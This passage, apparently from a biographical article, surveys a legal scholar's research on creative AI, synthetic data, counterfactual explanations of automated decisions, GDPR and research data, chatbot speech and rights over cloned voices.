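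The EU's Court of Justice has since set a clearer standard. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's credit as insufficient. On 27 February 2025 the court ruled that the customer must be able to understand which personal data the company used and how. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains that simply handing over an algorithm is not enough, but that telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation, could be appropriate.

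The company has to describe the procedure it "actually applied", whereas DataBait could only provide a guess. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

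## Synthetic data, explanations and voices: research in Sweden

In Sweden, de Vries turned from the sorting systems studied in her thesis to models that make things. Her CreAI project, which she brought from Lund and Stockholm to Uppsala, covered data protection, intellectual property, freedom of expression and cybercrime. In a 2020 interview with Uppsala University, she described creative AI as a way to compose convincing new variations of existing patterns, such as anonymised data, false videos and artworks.

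### From classifying to creating

In *You never fake alone. Creative AI in action*, De Vries (2020) compares classifying AI to a child who can tell languages apart, and creative AI to a child who can speak one. At a language fair, a parent can point out who is speaking Japanese, Finnish or French until the child can distinguish the languages by a few obvious differences, without being able to speak any of them. Or the parent can name no languages and ask the child which voices seem to belong together, and why. After much longer exposure, the child may pick up the structure of a language and say things in it that nobody has said before.

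A creative model has a "latent space", which is the range of outputs it could produce. The model copies its examples if this range is too narrow and produces gibberish if it is too wide, like nearly all the books in Jorge Luis Borges's story about a library that holds every possible 410-page book. Training is meant to find a useful width between the two.

The article deals with two kinds of model from 2013 and 2014. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses its examples and rebuilds them with some random variation. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks, one producing fakes and the other trying to tell them from real examples, and each improves in response to the other. De Vries imagines someone learning to write like Jane Austen without ever reading her, guided only by a judge who catches the fakes. If the judge doesn't penalise a lack of range, the writer may produce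 endless versions of *Sense and Sensibility* and ignore the other novels. Both kinds of model have since largely given way to diffusion models, which build an image or sound out of noise step by step, and transformers, the networks behind chatbots.

De Vries's division of the uses of creative AI has lasted better than the models:

- **Understanding.** People can explore what a model has learned by asking it for examples. A model trained on every book in the British Library could turn *Jane Eyre* into the Yellow Pages step by step, and the versions in between would give clues about which differences between books it had picked up.
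- **Representation.** Synthetic data can stand in for real data. Astronomers use them to guess what uncharted parts of the universe look like, and researchers can use them to fill gaps in their records or replace personal data.
- **Creation.** Some outputs stand on their own. A soup made from a generated recipe tastes good or it doesn't, however much it resembles other soups.

The uses overlap. The Next Rembrandt, a project to generate new paintings in Rembrandt's style, was mainly a creative use, but it depended on people finding the result typical of Rembrandt. The distinction still matters because mistakes have different consequences. An odd soup is harmless, but synthetic patient data used in place of real data can mislead a doctor. When data is missing, there may also be nothing to check the guess against, since nobody knows how the stars are distributed in an uncharted part of the sky.

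### Judging a fake by how well it is made

De Vries thinks the distinction between fact and fabrication is less useful than people expect. Photographers have always chosen what to show, and data always result from decisions about what to record. With synthetic data, she writes, "the question is whether it is fabricated well!" The answer depends partly on the standards of the practice that uses the data, such as journalism or medical research, and partly on statistical measures such as reliability and representativeness. A synthetic text about a political event must meet much higher standards than one describing a pair of trainers in an online shop.

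For example, a hospital might want to train a program on synthetic scans of tumours. Everyone involved would know the scans were fake. The hospital would need to check whether rare tumours appeared as often in the scans as in real patients and whether radiologists found the images plausible.

This way of thinking could weaken defences against disinformation. If everything is fabricated to some degree, a politician caught on genuine video can dismiss it as fabricated too. De Vries replies that her approach doesn't treat everything as equal. A president's whimsical tweet and a serious investigation are both made by someone, but they don't meet the same standards. She considers detection technology very useful as long as it doesn't distract from the broader question of quality. She compares it to spam filtering, where new kinds of spam always get past the filter.

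Her reply answers the charge of relativism because the standards come from journalism, not the forger. A deepfake of a minister taking a bribe fails them however convincing it looks. But applying the standards requires some knowledge of where the video came from. Someone who receives it on a phone can't check how it was made, and first needs a label, a detection tool or a trusted source. De Vries's test is therefore useful alongside asking whether something is fake, but it can't replace that question.

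In the 2020 interview, she argued that creative AI was probably a greater danger to private lives than to democracy. Journalists and organisations spend money on verifying news, but people who are blackmailed or bullied with a fake have less protection. This raises the question in criminal law of when publishing a synthetic image counts as slander or insult. *Synthetic Manipulation and Electoral Integrity* (2025) returns to the danger to democracy, and finds that EU rules still leave significant gaps and that responses to deepfakes need to be faster. Speed matters because a correction published after election day is too late to change votes.

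De Vries also sees a use for deliberately unrepresentative data. Parents read their children stories about female pirates and black doctors to shape how the children see the world, even if the stories don't match the statistics. Developers could likewise train a classifying system on data that reflect how things ought to be. They would have to decide which kind of fairness they wanted, but de Vries considers this more honest than presenting the system as neutral.

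The method is limited by the real data available. Suppose an employer has records of 90 successful men and 10 successful women, and adds 80 synthetic women to balance them. The model can only base the 80 on the 10 real women. If all 10 worked in sales, the new data may show women succeeding only in sales.

Much of the article is about how fakes involve other actors, as its title suggests. De Vries borrows a scheme from the linguist Algirdas Greimas, who analysed stories by the roles in them, such as subject, helper and opponent. Creative AI can be an opponent to people when a deepfake deceives them, or to another machine when a tiny sticker on a traffic sign makes a self-driving car leave its lane. It can be a helper when it supplies extra training examples. The scheme helps readers ask who benefits from a system and who could oppose it, but it doesn't settle who is responsible, because the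 same system can have different roles depending on who tells the story.

### What would have changed the decision

Synthetic data can also help to explain automated decisions, a problem de Vries had worked on since DataBait. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to differ for the outcome to change. De Vries finds this close to how people explain things to each other. Students who challenge a grade often want to know how they could have done better, and none has ever asked her for a brain scan or a record of every exam she has marked.

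In an invented example, a bank gives loan applicants one point for every €100 of monthly income and three points for every year in their current job, and subtracts two points for every €1,000 of debt. It lends to anyone with at least 40 points. One applicant earns €2,800 a month, has been in her job for four years and owes €3,000. She gets 34 points, so the bank refuses her a loan.

| | Income | Job | Debt | Total |
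|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 28 | 12 | −6 | 34 |
| Income of €3,400 | 34 | 12 | −6 | 40 |
| Six years in the job | 28 | 18 | −6 | 40 |
| No debt | 28 | 12 | 0 | 40 |
| Income of €3,000 and debt of €1,000 | 30 | 12 | −2 | 40 |

The bank can tell her about any of these alternatives without revealing its formula, which is part of the method's appeal. When a model is too complicated to write out like this, a program has to search for an alternative. If *f* is the model and *x* is the applicant's data, the program looks for the data *x′* closest to *x* for which *f*(*x′*) is an approval. The result describes a synthetic person, almost identical to the applicant, who would have got the loan.

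The difficulty is in defining "closest". There is no obvious way to say whether €600 more a month is a smaller change than two more years in the job. If the applicant has savings, she could pay off her debt immediately, which might be the easiest change.

De Vries calls this the Rashomon problem, after the Japanese film in which different accounts of the same events are equally convincing. Her example is an online seller whom a platform has banned for suspected fraud. The platform might say that he would not have been banned if he had worked 40% less at night, had one more star in his reviews, or had a bank account in the EU. Each explanation could be true, and each would suggest a different reason for the ban.

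Listing all the explanations could overwhelm the seller or reveal too much about the model, but choosing between them is a value judgement. The platform might leave out that a seller of the other sex would have passed, because the seller can't easily act on it, but this omission could also conceal discrimination. De Vries accepts that someone has to make such choices, and objects only when they are presented as neutral mathematics. A partial solution would be to give the seller the explanations he can act on and let a regulator see the rest.

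In the subtitle of *Algodicy*, De Vries (2022) asks whether counterfactual explanations can empower people subject to algorithmic decisions. The title appears to combine "algorithm" with "theodicy", Leibniz's word for justifying God despite the suffering in the world. She had given a mixed answer the year before in a London seminar, *How to open an algorithmic black box?* (De Vries, 2021). She argued that imagining a different outcome is an important part of holding someone to account, but that people can see an explanation without understanding it, and that an explanation can even make a system seem more reliable than it is.

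A counterfactual helps the applicant in the example, at least if she can find €3,000. But it doesn't bind the bank, which could raise its threshold to 44 points before she applies again. It also doesn't explain why years in the job should count, which matters if she started only four years ago because she had been caring for a child. Because a counterfactual shows her how to satisfy the bank's rule but leaves the rule unchanged, de Vries also wants people to ask whether the system is necessary.

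### Research data and the GDPR

In Copenhagen, de Vries sometimes acted as a go-between for researchers and the university's data protection officer. She compares the "GDPR-anxiety" she met there to the nervousness a dentist must sense in patients. *A Researcher's Guide for Using Personal Data and Non-Personal Data Surrogates* assures researchers that the regulation is friendlier to them than they may think. Its research exception extends to privately funded work and limits some rights of the people whose data are used, such as the right to have data erased. But researchers still have to decide which data they need, why and for how long. A team that collected passengers' facial expressions and ways of walking to detect Covid-19 would have to consider these questions again before using the data to find people without a bus ticket.

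Researchers who want to avoid the GDPR could use data about the dead, whom it doesn't cover. Member states may add their own protection, as Denmark does for ten years after death, but Sweden and the Netherlands have no such rule. Genetic data remain a problem because they almost always reveal something about living relatives. Research ethics rules may also apply even when data protection law does not.

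The more common solution is to anonymise the data. But de Vries points out that a record of a female academic of Dutch origin working in public law at Uppsala identifies her even without her name. Removing enough details to hide her could make the record useless. Synthetic data might avoid this trade-off, because a model can learn the statistical properties of real records and produce new ones that don't describe any real person.

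De Vries is cautious about this. If a dataset contains 100,000 human faces and five cat faces, she explains, the synthetic cats will probably look very much like the real ones, because the model had too few cats to generalise from. In medical records, the same problem would affect patients with a rare disease, who may have the most to lose if someone recognises them.

### Chatbots, public authorities and repairs

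At Uppsala, de Vries also wrote about whether freedom of expression covers text that no human has written. *Let the Robot Speak! AI-Generated Speech and Freedom of Expression* (2022) appeared in a yearbook on free speech. She presented a two-page version, *Let the Chatbot Speak! Freedom of Expression and Synthetic Media* (2022), at a workshop on using AI against disinformation.

Freedom of expression normally protects a speaker, and a chatbot may not legally count as one. *Speech without a speaker* (Bassini, 2025) considers basing protection on people's right to receive information instead. If a government forbade chatbots to mention a corruption scandal, their users would lose information whether or not a chatbot had any rights. This argument is weaker when a chatbot falsely accuses a private person, because readers have little legitimate interest in receiving the accusation. De Vries returned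 to the status of machines in a 2024 chapter, "Rivers and robots as legal subjects?".

She has also worked on three joint projects listed on her Uppsala University staff page. From 2023 to 2025, she and André Holzapfel, of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, led a study of the EU Data Act and small and medium-sized firms in Sweden's creative industry. The Data Act gives users of connected products access to the data those products generate. A small recording studio, for example, could request data from its equipment but might not have anyone who could use it.

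Stefan Larsson's project on automated decisions in public administration, ADM GOV, runs from 2022 to 2026, and de Vries's part falls mainly in the last three years. Counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have changed a decision, are less adequate in public administration than in banking. A refused borrower can try another bank, but someone whose benefit claim fails usually has only one authority to go to. That person needs to know whether the decision was lawful as well as what to change next time.

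The third project, led by the Uppsala sociologist Sebastian Abrahamsson from 2023 to 2025, was about the right to repair digital products. Owners with the correct spare part may still be unable to repair a device if the manufacturer's software rejects the part. De Vries's 2023 opinion for the law faculty on the EU's repair directive dealt with the same subject.

### VOICE

The Swedish Research Council awarded VOICE SEK 17,985,000 for 2025–2030. De Vries's colleagues on the project are Holzapfel, who works on media technology, Karl Berglund, a literary scholar who studies audiobooks, and Kıvanç Tatar, an artist and AI researcher at Chalmers University of Technology. According to Uppsala University's *VOICE*, the team also includes a doctoral student and has a network of 25 to 35 researchers and "critical friends". The team plans to develop practical tools that strengthen people's rights over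 their voices.

De Vries had already worked with Tatar and the singer and researcher Kelsey Cotton on "Singing for the Missing", a 2024 conference paper about bringing the body back into AI voice technology. The paper forms part of Cotton's thesis. In *Musical AI Voices*, Cotton (2024) criticises developers for taking recordings from sites such as YouTube and SoundCloud without the singers' consent, as if a voice were raw material with no body attached. She also wants voice datasets to include more accents and a wider range of gender-diverse voices. But she performs with AI voices herself and values sounds that would be dangerous or impossible for a human throat.

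VOICE has five themes, which could raise questions like these:

| Theme | A possible question |
|---|---|
| Authenticity and syntheticity | Should listeners know that nobody read their audiobook aloud? |
| Dead and living voices | May a publisher have a dead author read a new book? |
| Physicality and disembodiment | What claim does a singer have on a model of her voice? |
| Consumer choice and "voice bubbles" | What happens if people only choose voices that sound like their own? |
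| Power and bottom-up legal issues | Can a little-known narrator refuse a contract that allows cloning? |

The technology has made these questions practical. Biometric Update's *Voice clones can sound as real as human voices says new research* reports on a Queen Mary University of London study in which average listeners could no longer tell cloned voices from real ones.

Swedish law gives voices only piecemeal protection. An advertiser needs consent to use someone's name or picture, but *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*, by the Swedish law firm Lindahl, explains that this rule doesn't extend to voices. An advertisement that cloned an actor's voice without using the actor's name or picture would therefore fall outside it. The actor might still be able to rely on the GDPR or defamation law, depending on the case. Denmark has proposed a general right to one's appearance and voice, which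 Sweden lacks.

The dead have even less protection. One of the project's examples is an audiobook in the voice of Astrid Lindgren, the Swedish children's author, who died in 2002. The GDPR doesn't cover her, and even Denmark's ten years of protection after death would have run out. Her heirs might have some control through copyright in her books or rights in particular recordings, but neither covers the sound of her voice.

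Copyright matters most when developers train a model, because training requires them to copy recordings. De Vries considered a similar case, a digital teacher trained on a lecturer's recorded lectures, in her introduction to de Vries and Dahlberg's *Law, AI and Digitalisation* (2022). Swedish teachers normally own the copyright in their teaching materials, though the university may have some right to use them. Lecturers who agree to be recorded can expect students to watch the recording again, but they may not expect it to be used to train a digital replacement. De Vries thought lawyers could analyse both uses with the same concepts, even if they reached different conclusions.

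The term "deepfake" has no standard definition, but Portante and D'Alessandro (2026) note in *Modern problems do not require modern solutions* that it generally includes synthetic audio. The EU's AI Act now imposes transparency obligations on such audio, as the law firm CMS points out. Companies that provide AI systems have to consider how to mark the output, and those that use them professionally have to consider how the audience will perceive it.

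A label tells listeners that a voice is synthetic, but it doesn't give the voice's owner any control. Voice-Swap, which sells AI voice tools and so has an interest in licensing, rightly points out that a correctly labelled clone can still be unauthorised. If a publisher clones a narrator's voice without asking and prints "AI-generated voice" on the cover, the buyer knows what they are getting, but the narrator has still lost the work. Labelling mainly serves the audience, so it addresses only part of what VOICE set out to study.

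The project held its opening conference in Uppsala on 15 April 2026, together with a research cluster on AI, culture and memory led by Anna Foka, a professor of digital humanities. According to Uppsala University's programme, Berglund and the doctoral student Sarah Hedman-Dybeck were to speak about attitudes to audiobooks with AI narrators. Other sessions covered musicians' use of AI and the management of cultural data, and there were performances with AI and voice in the evening. None of the three sessions was specifically about law. That fits the project's aim of not leaving the subject to "isolated legal analysis", but it also means that most of the legal work is still to come. The project's page doesn't yet list any findings.
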